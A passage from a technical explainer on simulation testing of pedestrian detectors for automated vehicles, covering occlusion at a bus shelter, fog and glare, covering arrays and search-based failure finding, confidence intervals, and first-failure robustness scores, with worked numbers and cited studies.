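metres from the centre line. A pedestrian x₂ metres ahead is visible once they are closer to the centre line than that. With the edge 3 metres to the side and 29 metres ahead, a pedestrian 30 metres ahead comes into view 3 × 30/29 = 3.1 metres from the centre line.

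In the most dangerous case, the pedestrian would reach the centre line at the same moment as the car. If the car travels at speed v and the pedestrian walks at speed u, the pedestrian is still u·x₂/v metres from the centre line when the car is x₂ metres away. Setting this equal to a·x₂/x₁ gives x₁ = a·v/u. If the pedestrian's path is g metres beyond the shelter's edge, they come into view when the car is

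x₂ = a·v/u + g

metres away. For a = 3 metres, v = 13.4 m/s, u = 1.4 m/s and g = 1 metre, that is 29.7 metres, which matches the 30 metres assumed for the bus shelter so far. The time from first sight to impact is roughly a/u, or just over two seconds, and hardly depends on the car's speed. Driving more slowly helps because the car then needs less time to stop.

Subtracting the stopping distance and dividing by v gives the time left for detection. The table uses the earlier stopping distances of 19.5 metres on a dry road and 24.7 metres on a wet one, which already include half a second before the brakes act.

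| Shelter edge to centre line | Pedestrian's speed | Distance at first sight | Time to detect, dry | Time to detect, wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 1.4 m/s | 39.3 m | 1.5 s | 1.1 s |
| 3 m | 1.4 m/s | 29.7 m | 0.8 s | 0.4 s |
| 2 m | 1.4 m/s | 20.1 m | under 0.1 s | none |
| 3 m | 2.8 m/s | 15.4 m | none | none |

In the last row, even a perfect detector could not prevent the collision, although braking on a dry road would reduce the impact speed from 48 to about 27 km/h. Counting this run as a detection failure would attribute to the detector a collision caused by the street layout.

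The formula treats the pedestrian as a point, but a body 50 cm wide takes about a third of a second to clear the edge, so each pedestrian is partly hidden for about the first ten frames. On the wet road in the second row, only about 0.2 seconds remain once the whole body is in view. A detector that needs most of the body in view will leave almost no time for anything besides detection.

### Measuring the delay

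The detection delay is the time between the first frame with visible pedestrian pixels and the first correct box. Comparing it with the partial-cover results helps locate the cause of a long delay. A detector that can recognise a half-hidden pedestrian should find one emerging at walking pace within about 0.2 seconds. If the braking system takes 0.6 seconds to register the same person, the software that confirms detections across several frames may be responsible.

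In *CarlaNCAP*, Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025) rebuilt several Euro NCAP tests in CARLA. In one, an adult walks out from behind parked cars as a car approaches at 20 to 60 km/h. They accepted a detection only after three consecutive frames, and counted a collision as avoided if the car still had time to brake. Faster R-CNN detected the pedestrian in 13.97% of frames and early enough to avoid 65.63% of the collisions, but at 55 km/h it detected the pedestrian too late.

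The 13.97% includes frames in which the parked cars hid the pedestrian completely, so it doesn't measure recall for visible pedestrians. At least one of 12 roadside cameras detected the pedestrian in 98.93% of frames, so the pedestrian was easy enough to recognise from elsewhere. The three-frame rule also adds a delay of at least 0.2 seconds between the first and third detections, because the cameras recorded ten frames a second. A car at 30 mph travels 2.7 metres in that time.

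Assumptions about braking matter as much. In *CarlaNCAP*, Gamerdinger and colleagues allowed only 25 milliseconds for processing and communication and assumed a deceleration of 7.72 m/s². A car at 30 mph then stops in 12 metres, compared with 19.5 under the assumptions used for the bus shelter. In the published layouts for the child test in Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), the parked vehicles are about 1 metre from the side of the car and the child crosses 1 metre beyond them. If the car is 1.8 metres wide and the child moves at 5 km/h, the child comes into view at about 19 metres. A car at 30 mph can stop in that distance under the *CarlaNCAP* assumptions but not quite under the bus shelter ones.

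Small differences in detection distance can affect whether a vehicle brakes. In *CARE* (2026), a study of lidar in CARLA, a pedestrian darted out from behind a parked vehicle. Systems that also used camera information detected the pedestrian at about 15 metres and braked in every run. One that relied on past lidar data detected the pedestrian at 11.9 metres and braked in three runs out of five. The camera information came from the simulator's ground-truth bounding boxes, so the result is little evidence of how well real camera detectors perform.

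Running the bus shelter scene with a perfect detector gives a baseline that shows which collisions better detection could prevent. In *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (2025), the emergency brake triggers as soon as a crossing pedestrian is in the car's line of sight. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a rule-based driver that waits half a second after the pedestrian first becomes visible and then brakes at up to 8 m/s².

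Whether the pedestrian was visible before being hidden also matters. *Reinforcement Learning Enhancement Using Vector Semantic Representation and Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) includes pedestrians who are briefly visible before a stationary vehicle hides them, and others who stay hidden until they cross. A detector that processes each image separately cannot use the earlier view, but tracking software might keep a record of the person.

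### Fog and glare on top of occlusion

Occlusion hides part of the pedestrian's outline, and fog reduces the contrast of the rest. If a pole hides half of the outline and fog leaves 41% of the contrast, as in the earlier example, a crude estimate of the remaining edge information is 0.5 × 0.41, or about a fifth. Detectors don't simply add up edges, so this estimate is only a reason to test occlusion and fog together.

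The earlier hypothetical detector, which needs a quarter of the clear-air contrast, can find a pedestrian at distances up to 0.46 times the visibility. The shelter limits detection of an emerging pedestrian to 29.7 metres, so fog should make no difference until visibility drops below about 65 metres. At 50 metres' visibility, the detector should find the pedestrian at 23 metres, which is still early enough on a dry road but too late on a wet one. If it misses the pedestrian at 27 metres when visibility is 80 metres, the fog and the shelter are compounding each other, probably because a partly visible person needs more contrast than a fully visible one.

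Low sun behind the scene can turn both the pedestrian and the shelter's frame black, erasing the edge between them. The detector may then mistake the emerging pedestrian for part of the shelter. The shelter can also remove the glare by blocking the sun. For a camera 1.3 metres above the road, a shelter 2.5 metres tall and 29 metres away hides a sun directly behind it at altitudes below about 2.4°. An engineer who adds a shelter to an existing glare run should check that the sun is still in view.

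### Missed or invisible

The occlusion ratio can't show whether fog has hidden a pedestrian, because the mask marks the pedestrian's pixels even when they look exactly like their surroundings. To check this, the engineer renders the scene again without the pedestrian, keeping the obstacle and the weather, and compares the two images within the pedestrian's mask. Rain and drifting fog must be identical in both renders. If no pixel differs, the pedestrian is invisible in that frame, and no detector could find them from those pixels. If the images differ clearly and the detector produced no correct box, it missed the pedestrian. Differences of one or two brightness levels are harder to classify, so the engineer should set a minimum difference before looking at the results.

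Suppose the shelter completely hides the pedestrian in 40 of a run's 90 frames, and fog makes the pedestrian invisible in another 10. If the detector finds the pedestrian in 30 of the remaining 40 frames, its recall is 0.33 over the whole run but 0.75 over the frames in which detection was possible. The 50 frames in which the pedestrian was invisible still count when judging whether the car was driving too fast for the street.

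Real photographs don't allow this check, but *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* comes close by sorting missed people according to what hid them. It separates out 348 clearly visible pedestrians who appear large enough to be within about 22 metres, its estimate of the braking distance at 30 km/h. At the most favourable confidence thresholds, which were low, none of the 44 detectors missed more than one of these pedestrians. But even the detector with the fewest false alarms unrelated to any pedestrian produced about one for every two images. A car could hardly brake for every false alarm, so systems wait for several frames and lose time when somebody steps out from behind a shelter.

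A high confidence score doesn't prove that the detector has found the hidden person. In *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (2026), a study of robots looking for objects in clutter, the confidence of the detector Grounding DINO did not correlate with how much of the target was visible, and it stayed high when the box was in the wrong place. Pedestrian detectors may behave differently, but a bus shelter often has other people waiting in it or a face on a poster, and a detector could box one of those instead. A box therefore counts as a detection only if it overlaps the pedestrian who is about to step out.

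## Choosing which combinations to run

A detector that works in fog alone and with an obstacle alone may fail when both are present, so a sweep has to include combinations. The number of combinations grows so quickly that engineers often have to choose which ones to run. The right choice depends on whether they want to map the detector's behaviour, list its failures or estimate how often it fails.

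### Changing one condition at a time

Suppose each condition at the bus shelter has three settings. Rain falls at 0, 10 or 50 mm/h, and the sun is straight ahead at an elevation of 45°, 10° or 5°. The air is clear or has a visibility of 250 or 100 metres, which leaves 70% or 41% of the pedestrian's contrast at 30 metres. An obstacle covers 0, 30 or 60% of the pedestrian's body. The simplest sweep starts with every condition at its mildest setting and changes one condition at a time, which takes nine runs.

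All nine runs can pass even if the detector has a serious weakness. Suppose the detector needs at least a quarter of the pedestrian's edge information. The thicker fog leaves 41% and the larger obstacle leaves 40%, so it finds the pedestrian in both runs. By the earlier crude estimate, the two together leave 0.41 × 0.40, or 16%, so it would miss the pedestrian. The sweep doesn't reveal this because it never combines the two.

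Real detectors can respond to combinations of factors in unexpected ways. In *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2019) placed a pedestrian near a car and changed only the car's model, its colour and the colour of the pedestrian's trousers. When the car and trousers were both white, the detector found the pedestrian and missed the car. With a different model of white car, it found the car and missed the pedestrian, so the colour of the trousers alone could not predict which one it would miss.

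### Nine runs that cover every pair

A full factorial design runs every combination, so four conditions at three settings each require 3⁴ = 81 runs. Each further condition at three settings triples the number. The weather grid in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* took 972 runs.

A covering array is much smaller because it only has to include every pair of settings at least once. For the bus shelter, nine runs are enough:

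| Run | Rain | Sun altitude | Visibility | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 45° | clear | 0% |
| 2 | none | 10° | 250 m | 30% |
| 3 | none | 5° | 100 m | 60% |
| 4 | 10 mm/h | 45° | 250 m | 60% |
| 5 | 10 mm/h | 10° | 100 m | 0% |
| 6 | 10 mm/h | 5° | clear | 30% |
| 7 | 50 mm/h | 45° | 100 m | 30% |
| 8 | 50 mm/h | 10° | clear | 60% |
| 9 | 50 mm/h | 5° | 250 m | 0% |

Any two columns contain all nine pairs of their settings. There are six ways to choose two columns, so the table covers 54 pairs, each exactly once. Changing one condition at a time also takes nine runs but covers only 30 of those pairs. It misses the 24 pairs in which both conditions differ from the baseline, including the pair of fog and obstacle in the example.

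Covering arrays grow slowly as conditions are added. Seven conditions with three settings each have 2,187 combinations, but an array of a dozen or so runs covers every pair of settings. According to *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), finding the smallest possible array is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast for every problem. Engineers instead use software that finds a reasonably small one. *A Tutorial on Sim-ATAV* (2019) shows how to enter the settings into one such program, ACTS, and use a script to simulate each row of the resulting table.

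### What pairwise coverage misses

The nine runs can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine. The four conditions have 108 possible three-way combinations of settings, and the nine runs include 36 of them. Covering all 108 takes at least 27 runs.

One overwhelming condition can also hide the effects of the others. If the detector never finds a pedestrian who is 60% covered, runs 3, 4 and 8 all fail and provide no information about the other pairs in them. Lowering the largest occlusion ratio to, say, 45% and repeating those runs fixes this. Further runs are also needed to find the cause of a failure. If run 5 fails, for example, the cause could be the rain, the sun, the fog or any combination of them.

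Supporters of covering arrays point to evidence from ordinary software. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2018) cites studies in which combinations of two to four inputs reveal more than 90% of failures. It's unclear how well that figure applies to neural networks, because a software fault is often in one branch of code that particular inputs trigger, whereas a detector's score can fall gradually as several mild problems add up.

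The guarantee also depends on how the engineer divides the conditions into factors. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, makes this point about treating each altered image as a single factor. If an engineer treated the 27 combinations of rain, sun and fog at the bus shelter as one factor called "weather", covering every pair of weather and occlusion would take all 81 runs.

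### Checking whether two conditions interact

If two conditions act independently, the recall for both together should be the product of their separate recalls. *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) uses this to test for interactions. Suppose the detector finds every pedestrian in clear conditions, 90% of them in fog and 80% behind a panel. The expected recall for fog and panel together under independence is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. With 200 pedestrians, chance would rarely shift the result by more than about 6 percentage points, so a measured recall of 50% would be strong evidence of an interaction.

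Their software runs every test with at most two altered conditions and trains a small model to predict the rest. For three conditions at six levels, it runs 91 tests and predicts the remaining 125. Across five tasks, including YOLOv11 on 1,000 driving images, its average predictions for groups of tests were mostly within 7 percentage points of the true values. The largest error, nearly 11 points, was in the group with the most severe conditions, which matter most for safety. The driving task altered scale, position, contrast and brightness, so the method still needs testing in rain and fog. For the bus shelter, the method would need 33 of the 81 runs.

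### Random and space-filling sampling

A covering array with three fog settings leaves the densities between them untested. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes one solution, which is to treat each setting as an interval and draw a specific value from it.

Another option is to draw each run's conditions at random. This is easy and needs no prior idea of where failures lie, but it leaves gaps. If an engineer picks nine random fog settings on a scale from 0 to 1, the largest untested stretch covers 29% of the scale on average, compared with 10% if the settings are evenly spaced. Random draws also need more runs to cover every pair of settings. With three settings per condition, it takes about 60 random runs to be 95% sure of including all 54 pairs, which the table covers in nine runs.

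Space-filling sampling places each new run in a part of the range that earlier runs have left empty. A Halton sequence, for example, sets fog to 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8 and so on of its range. It splits the next condition's range into thirds and the one after that into fifths, so the conditions don't rise and fall together. If only fog matters, 81 such runs test 81 fog densities, while a full grid of 81 runs tests three.

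*Paracosm* (Majumdar, Mathur and colleagues, 2019) combines the two ideas. For discrete settings, such as the number of lanes, it requires tests to cover every pair or triple of values. For continuous settings, such as fog, it measures dispersion, the size of the largest region without a test. For the bus shelter scene, the type of pedestrian and the kind of obstacle belong in the covering array, and fog density and sun angle suit a space-filling sample.

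### How a search moves towards failure

Grids and samples fix their runs in advance, while a search algorithm chooses the next conditions based on the results so far. After each run, the simulator returns a danger score, and the algorithm proposes conditions similar to those that scored worst.

Ebadi, Moghadam and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection*, used an evolutionary version of this idea. For the bus shelter, it would work as follows:

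1. Express each condition as a number from −1 to +1. On a rain scale from 0 to 50 mm/h, 0.5 means 37.5 mm/h.
2. Draw ten random sets of conditions, run them and score each one. A suitable score is the distance at which the detector finds the pedestrian minus the 19.5 metres that the car needs to stop. Lower scores are more dangerous.
3. Pick a few of the ten at random and keep the one with the lowest score as a parent. Repeat until there are ten parents, some of which may be the same.
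4. Alter the parents' numbers, usually by a little, to make ten new sets of conditions.
5. Run and score the new sets, then return to step 3. Stop after 20 rounds, or 200 runs.

Suppose the detector finds the pedestrian at 21 metres in a run with 90 metres of visibility and 40% of the body covered. The score is 1.5. Another run, with 140 metres of visibility and 20% of the body covered, scores 6.5. If both are among the few picked in step 3, the first becomes the parent. A small change to it gives a run with 80 metres of visibility and 45% of the body covered. In that run the detector finds the pedestrian at 18 metres, and the score is −1.5, which counts as a failure.

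The score has to vary gradually. If the simulator returned only "found in time" or "found too late", every passing run would get the same score, and the algorithm would have no basis for choosing the next combination.

### The search on Baidu Apollo

Ebadi and colleagues ran their search on Apollo, the self-driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, for a testing competition in 2021. A pedestrian crossed from the right in the SVL simulator, and the search could change the pedestrian's path, speed and colour, the time of day and the weather. Each run took about ten seconds. The danger score was

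(sum of distances to other road users) − (length of the car's journey) − 1,000 × (number of accidents),

with lower values again more dangerous. The middle term stops the search from favouring runs in which the car hardly moves.

In 200 runs each, the search caused twice as many collisions as random testing, and they were more varied. But many did not recur when Ebadi and colleagues repeated the run with identical settings, because Apollo behaves slightly differently each time.

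Despite the paper's title, the experiment provides little evidence about pedestrian detection. The simulator sent Apollo the true positions of objects, so fog and rain could not hide the pedestrian from a camera. The collisions came from how Apollo planned and drove, or from the limits of the simulation.

*A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) notes that ComOpT, a tool based on covering arrays, also found numerous Apollo failures.

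### Sim-ATAV's jaywalking pedestrian

In 2018, Tuncali and colleagues combined covering arrays with a search in a framework called Sim-ATAV. Their test included a working detector. A car whose only sensor was a camera drove down a one-way street between parked cars, and a pedestrian walked out from between two of them, crossed in front of the car and then turned back.

The scene had 16 parameters: the colours and models of five cars, the colours of the pedestrian's shirt and trousers, fog (on or off), two vehicle positions and the pedestrian's speed. With four values for each position and for the speed, there are about 31 billion combinations. A covering array of 47 runs included all 2,562 pairs of parameter values.

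The framework then took the most promising of the 47 runs, kept the colours, models and fog fixed, and searched over the positions and speed. This second step is falsification, a search for conditions that violate a stated requirement. The search used simulated annealing, which makes small random changes and keeps those that improve the score. Early on, it also keeps some that make the score worse, so it doesn't get stuck near the first dangerous case it finds.

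Collisions were easy to produce with such a simple driving program, so the team looked for borderline cases, in which the car barely touched something or barely missed it. They tried each method 20 times, with 200 runs each time. On average, the covering array followed by simulated annealing came closest to the borderline. The covering array followed by random sampling came next, and random sampling alone did worst. The study offers a good plan for combining methods, but it can't show how dense the fog has to be because it used only two fog settings.

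### ANTI-CARLA

In *ANTI-CARLA*, Ramakrishna, Luo and colleagues (2022) tested a camera-based driving program called Learning by Cheating, which had scored 100% on CARLA's original benchmark. They varied cloud, rain, time of day and traffic in 100 scenes in each of two simulated towns, first at random and then with a guided search. When a random scene went badly, the search tried similar conditions. Otherwise it drew new ones from the whole range.

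| | Town 3 | Town 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, random sampling | 17% | 13% |
| Failures, guided search | 27% | 21% |
| Collisions, random sampling | 9% | 7% |
| Collisions, guided search | 13% | 10% |

The advantage is modest for a sample of 100 scenes per town. Across both towns, there were 48 failures in 200 scenes compared with 30, a difference that could occasionally arise by chance. Failures also included running a red light or stop sign and not finishing the route, so the figures do not measure how many pedestrians were missed.

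Ramakrishna and colleagues point out that the failures the search found clustered, mostly in heavy rain at dusk, which makes their causes easier to guess. Some clustering is inevitable, because the search runs more scenes close to each failure. To show that heavy rain at dusk is unusually dangerous, an engineer would have to compare the share of scenes that fail there with the share that fail elsewhere.

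### Newer methods that need fewer runs

All three studies are several years old, and later work has focused on learning more from each run. *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (Nejati, Sorokin and colleagues, 2023) reviews searches that use a surrogate, a model that needs little compute and is trained on the simulator's earlier results. The surrogate can predict a run's score or guide the search towards dangerous conditions. Some methods train several surrogates, use their predictions when they agree and run the simulator when they don't.

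*Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* presents ALONSO, a method that looks for the whole failure boundary instead of the worst case. Combining nine levels each of fog, low light and rain gives 729 settings. A statistical model estimates the detector's score at every untested setting and how uncertain each estimate is. ALONSO then tests the setting that should most reduce the uncertainty about which other settings pass or fail.

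For sets of three conditions, ALONSO stopped after an average of 69 settings. In 188 of 190 trials, it had by then misjudged at most 5% of the failing settings and at most 5% of the passing ones. With random sampling and the same stopping rule, only 44 trials reached that standard within the limit of 128 settings. ALONSO's two unsuccessful trials each missed one failing setting out of only six or thirteen, so even a good method can miss rare failures.

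The study tested vehicle detection in edited photographs, using all 7,481 KITTI training images for each setting. A single run at the bus shelter gives a much noisier result. The boundary also depends on the detector. Using one detector's boundary to predict another's results raised the error from about 1% to 34.5%, so an engineer will probably need to repeat the work after replacing the network.

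### Maps, failures and frequencies

| Method | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One condition at a time | Measuring each condition's own effect | Misses interactions |
| Full grid | Mapping behaviour across a few conditions | Number of runs |
| Covering array | Screening many conditions | Misses triples; leaves causes unclear |
| Space-filling sample | Exploring continuous ranges | Can miss small failure regions |
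| Random sample from real weather | Estimating how often failures occur | Few runs in rare weather |
| Search | Finding failures quickly | Gives no failure rate |

ANTI-CARLA's results show why a search can't estimate how often failures occur. The same driving program in the same town failed in 17% of scenes when they were chosen one way and 27% when they were chosen another. Neither figure is a failure rate for real roads, because even the random method chose heavy rain as often as dry weather.

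The share of runs with each condition can greatly change the measured miss rate. Suppose a detector misses 40% of pedestrians in heavy rain and 5% otherwise. If half the runs have heavy rain, it misses 22.5% overall. If heavy rain falls 1% of the time on real roads, the miss rate there is 5.35%. To estimate that rate, an engineer has to draw conditions as often as they occur on real roads, or weight the results of a grid by those frequencies.

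A search can also find collisions that better detection would not have prevented. Tuncali and colleagues warn that if the only requirement is "do not collide", the algorithm may learn to send a pedestrian into the car when no driver could stop. In the bus shelter scenario, it would move the shelter closer to the road and make the pedestrian run. Keeping the street layout fixed avoids this, as does checking each collision against the perfect-detector baseline.

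Once a search has found failures, software can look for conditions they share. Sorokin, Munaro and Safin (2023), in *OpenSBT*, searched for collisions with a pedestrian crossing the road and used a decision tree to derive a rule for when they occurred. In their CARLA example, the rule marked car speeds below 8.33 m/s (30 km/h) as dangerous. This is surprising, since a slower car needs less distance to stop. The result may reflect the timing of the crossing more than the braking system. A rule like this is a hypothesis to test with a small grid of simulations.

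### Combinations that can't happen

A simulator can render conditions that don't occur in reality, such as a road that is still dry after an hour of heavy rain. ALONSO ruled out rain and snow falling together, and ANTI-CARLA limited how quickly the weather could change between scenes.

Low sun in fog is a harder case because the fog can block the sun. Suppose the fog has a visibility of 100 metres and forms a layer 40 metres deep. Sunlight arriving at 10° passes through 230 metres of fog, and about a thousandth of the light gets through, which can still dazzle a camera. At 5° it passes through 460 metres, and only a millionth gets through. Run 3 in the nine-run table combines that fog with a sun at 5°, so the sun would be practically invisible and the run wouldn't test glare.

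Deleting run 3 would also remove five valid pairs that no other run covers, including dry weather with 60% occlusion. Two runs can replace it, both dry and with 60% occlusion. One has the sun at 5° in clear air, and the other has the sun at 45° with 100 metres' visibility. The array then has ten runs and covers every pair that can occur. With larger arrays, it is easier to give the software the forbidden pairs before it builds the array.

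Rare combinations should stay in the test set. Low sun during a downpour is unusual, but it happens when there is a gap between the clouds and the horizon. If the detector fails under a rare combination, the engineer can give that failure less weight when estimating how often failures will occur.

Software that adds fog and glare to finished images should add the fog first, because fog is in the street and glare arises in the lens. Otherwise, the software fades the glare as if it were part of the scene.

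### Seeds, pedestrians and places

Each row of the table is a cell, and a cell with more runs measures recall more precisely. If the true recall is 0.9, the measured recall will be within about 12 percentage points of it 95% of the time in a cell with 25 independent pedestrians, and within about 6 points in a cell with 100. If the detector finds all 100, its true miss rate could still be as high as 3%.

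Those margins hold only if the pedestrians differ. Suppose a cell shows ten people in ten poses each, and results for the same person have a correlation of 0.5. The 100 runs then carry about as much information as 100/(1 + 9 × 0.5) = 18 independent ones, and the margin widens to about 14 points. Using many people once each is better than using a few people many times. A reasonable cell might have 20 people, a quarter of them children, at five bus shelters with different backgrounds, and change the pose from run to run.

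Every cell should use the same 100 combinations of figure, pose and place. It should also use the same random seeds, the starting numbers a simulator uses to generate details such as the positions of raindrops. ALONSO reuses one seed for each image, so heavier rain adds drops to those already there. When a search finds a failure, however, the engineer should repeat the test with new seeds, since the failure may depend on a single raindrop in front of the pedestrian's head.

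### A two-stage plan for the bus shelter

In stage one, the engineer maps the detector's behaviour. Running ten cells 100 times each takes just under three hours at ten seconds a run. The full grid is also practical at that speed. It has 72 cells, excluding the nine that combine a sun at 5° with the thicker fog, and takes 20 hours. If each run takes five minutes, as Ramakrishna and colleagues report for their scenes, the ten cells take three and a half days and the full grid takes 25 days.

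If the engineer runs only the ten cells, each cell with poor recall needs follow-up runs that return one condition at a time to its mildest setting. For example, if run 5 fails with rain, low sun and fog, three more cells show whether the detector recovers without rain, without low sun or without fog.

In stage two, a search of about 200 runs starts from the two or three worst cells and varies the rain, sun angle, fog and occlusion continuously. The street layout and the pedestrian's speed stay fixed at values that would let the car stop in time if detection were perfect. The engineer repeats each new failure with five new seeds, then with the other figures and places. If the failure persists, its conditions become a new cell with the full 100 runs. These runs are needed to estimate the miss rate because the search targets failures, so its own results would overstate it.

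## Scoring the runs and locating the point of failure

The failure boundary depends on how failure is defined as well as on the weather. A detector that first finds the pedestrian in the last frame before impact has detected them, but too late for the car to stop. Before drawing a boundary, the engineer has to decide what counts as success in a single run and what share of runs must succeed.

### Recall in one cell

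Suppose one cell of the bus shelter sweep has 50 runs, each with a different pedestrian, and the detector finds 45 of them. The measured recall is 90%, but another 50 pedestrians would probably give a slightly different figure. The 95% interval for the true recall runs from about 79% to 96%. For a measured share p in n runs, with z = 1.96, its ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

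which here is (0.938 ± 0.092)/1.077. This is the Wilson interval. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 82% to 98% and breaks down near the ends of the scale. If the detector found all 50 pedestrians, the simple formula would give a recall of exactly 100% with no uncertainty. The Wilson interval would start at 93%.

If the requirement is a recall of at least 90%, 45 detections in 50 runs is inconclusive. The detector passes if the whole confidence interval lies above 90%, which requires all 50 detections, and fails if the whole interval lies below 90%, which happens only at 40 or fewer. Any result in between calls for more runs. With 100 runs, 96 detections are enough to pass.

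Two cells are easier to compare if both use the same pedestrians. Suppose the detector finds 45 of the 50 in one fog and 38 in a thicker one. The intervals for recall, 79–96% and 63–86%, overlap. But if the detector missed seven people in the thicker fog that it had found in the thinner one, and found no new ones, chance alone would produce such a one-sided change only 2 × 0.5⁷, or 1.6%, of the time. So the thicker fog almost certainly made detection worse, even though neither recall is known precisely.

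### Counting runs instead of frames

On a dry road, the camera takes about 23 frames before the car has to start reacting. The frames of one run show the same coat in the same fog against the same wall, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Counting 50 runs as 1,150 separate tests would therefore make the interval around 90% too narrow, at 88–92%.

*How Does Perception Affect Safety* (2023) assumes that frames are independent and uses recall to calculate how many frames the detector needs for its first success. Under that assumption, a detector with a recall of 0.5 per frame would miss a pedestrian 12 times in a row in only about one run in 4,000. But the detector might instead find half of the pedestrians in every frame, because their coats stand out, and never find the other half, because they blend into the street. Recall per frame would still be 0.5, but the car would fail to brake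 in half of the runs.

How far the assumption holds depends on the cause of the misses. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety arguments for perception software, treats errors caused by precipitation as independent from one moment to the next, but not errors caused by the reflective surface of an oncoming car, because that surface is there in every frame. By the same reasoning, misses caused by streaks of falling rain should be fairly independent, while those caused by uniform fog, low sun or a drop stuck to the windscreen should not, because these conditions persist for most of the approach.

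A single frame is a poor basis for judging a run, because consecutive frames differ and the detector's result can change between them. In *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, a detector's pass or fail result changed between consecutive frames in 11% of pairs in clear conditions and 17% in fog. In one drive with light fog and dim light, a detector found two of four vehicles in one frame, one in the next, and two in the frame after that.

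Results from *CarlaNCAP* show that frame recall is only loosely related to safety. Gamerdinger and colleagues found that the car's camera detected a cyclist emerging from behind a wall in 5.12% of frames, early enough to avoid about 33% of collisions. For the pedestrian behind parked cars, the figures were about 14% and 66%. For a cyclist riding in plain view ahead of the car, they were 89.20% and 100%. The share of collisions avoided rose with frame recall but could not be calculated from it.

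### Raising the weather until the output changes

Another way to locate failure is to worsen the weather in a single image until the detector's output changes. Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, did this with 100 photographs, 60 from dashcams and 40 from COCO, a general collection of labelled pictures. They applied seven filters (fog, rain, snow, sun flare, shadow, brightening and darkening) and raised the intensity of each from 0 to 100% in steps of 2.5%.

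For each image, the first-failure coefficient is the lowest filter strength at which the detector's output differs from its output on the original photograph. The output differs if the object's class changes or if the new box no longer overlaps the old one closely enough. The average first-failure coefficient is the mean over all images:

AFFC = (1/N) × Σ (first-failure coefficient of each image).

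If three images fail at filter strengths of 30, 60 and 90%, the average is 0.60. A higher average means the detector tolerates a stronger filter. The table gives the average for each of the three filters closest to the bus shelter sweep, followed by the standard deviation across images.

| Detector | Fog | Rain | Sun flare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.70 ± 0.18 | 0.62 ± 0.20 | 0.84 ± 0.14 |
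| YOLOv11s | 0.61 ± 0.28 | 0.40 ± 0.24 | 0.53 ± 0.26 |
| YOLOv5s | 0.59 ± 0.26 | 0.39 ± 0.26 | 0.50 ± 0.29 |
| Detectron2 | 0.54 ± 0.25 | 0.40 ± 0.21 | 0.55 ± 0.37 |

Across all seven filters, Faster R-CNN averaged 0.72 and the other three averaged between 0.40 and 0.44. The newer YOLO was barely better than the older one, but slightly worse in snow and shadow. The percentages are filter settings, and Pettersen and Zhu note that somebody still has to convert them into visibility and millimetres per hour before they can serve as operating limits.

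They also tested whether training on artificial weather raises the score. The detectors in this experiment came from a student racing team and were built to find traffic cones beside a track. The baseline averaged 0.839 over the seven filters. A version with extra training on artificial weather reached 0.896, and two later versions with still more training scored slightly lower. The score for sun flare rose from 0.65 to 0.925, rain and darkness improved by two to five percentage points, and the score for snow fell from 0.724 to 0.697 at best. The extra training images also included more orange cones, which had been scarce, so the weather images may not account for all of the improvement.

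### Failure relative to the detector's own output

The first-failure method compares the detector's results on the altered images with its own results on the originals. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two requirements. Correctness-preservation requires the detector to be as accurate on the altered images as on the originals, while prediction-preservation requires only that its answers stay the same.

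Comparing a detector's predictions in fog with its predictions in clear weather can reward errors and penalise corrections. If the detector mistakes a litter bin at the bus shelter for the pedestrian in clear weather and still does so in fog, the method counts the prediction as preserved. If the fog removes the false box, the method records a failure. The one advantage of comparing predictions is that it works on photographs without labels. A simulator supplies the true box in every frame, so there is no reason for a sweep to use clear-weather predictions as the reference instead.

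Pettersen and Zhu also scored only the best-recognised object in each image, which they acknowledge as a limitation. In a street scene, that object is often a large car nearby, so the score may depend little on how well the detector recognises the pedestrian. This method could also count failures that didn't happen. If a detector gives a car 0.90 and a pedestrian 0.89, slight fog may reverse their order, and the output then counts as changed although the detector still finds both.

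A relative score can even favour the wrong detector. The ALONSO study compared three vehicle detectors against labels and required an F1 score of at least 0.65. In clear images, YOLO11s scored 0.782, Faster R-CNN 0.734 and RT-DETR-L 0.699. At one combination of fog and very low light, they scored 0.643, 0.663 and 0.667, so only YOLO11s failed. RT-DETR-L lost just 5% of its clear-weather score, compared with 18% for YOLO11s, and would look the most robust. But across all 4,201 weather settings, RT-DETR-L met the requirement in only 489 and YOLO11s in 3,007. RT-DETR-L started so close to the limit that small losses usually put it below.

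### What the average hides

Pettersen and Zhu treat Faster R-CNN's average of 0.70 as a safety limit and suggest that relying on the detector becomes dangerous above 70% fog. By the time the fog reaches the average, though, the detector has probably failed on about half of the images. If the failure points follow a bell curve, which is only a rough assumption on a scale with fixed ends, it has already failed on 5% of them at

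0.70 − 1.645 × 0.184 = 0.40.

For YOLOv11s, the same calculation gives 0.611 − 1.645 × 0.275 = 0.16. The two averages differ by 9 percentage points, but the filter strengths at which 5% of images have failed differ by 24, because YOLOv11s is much less consistent from one image to the next. For a braking system, the failures at low filter strengths matter most. A plot of the share of images that still pass at each strength shows these failures and requires no extra runs.

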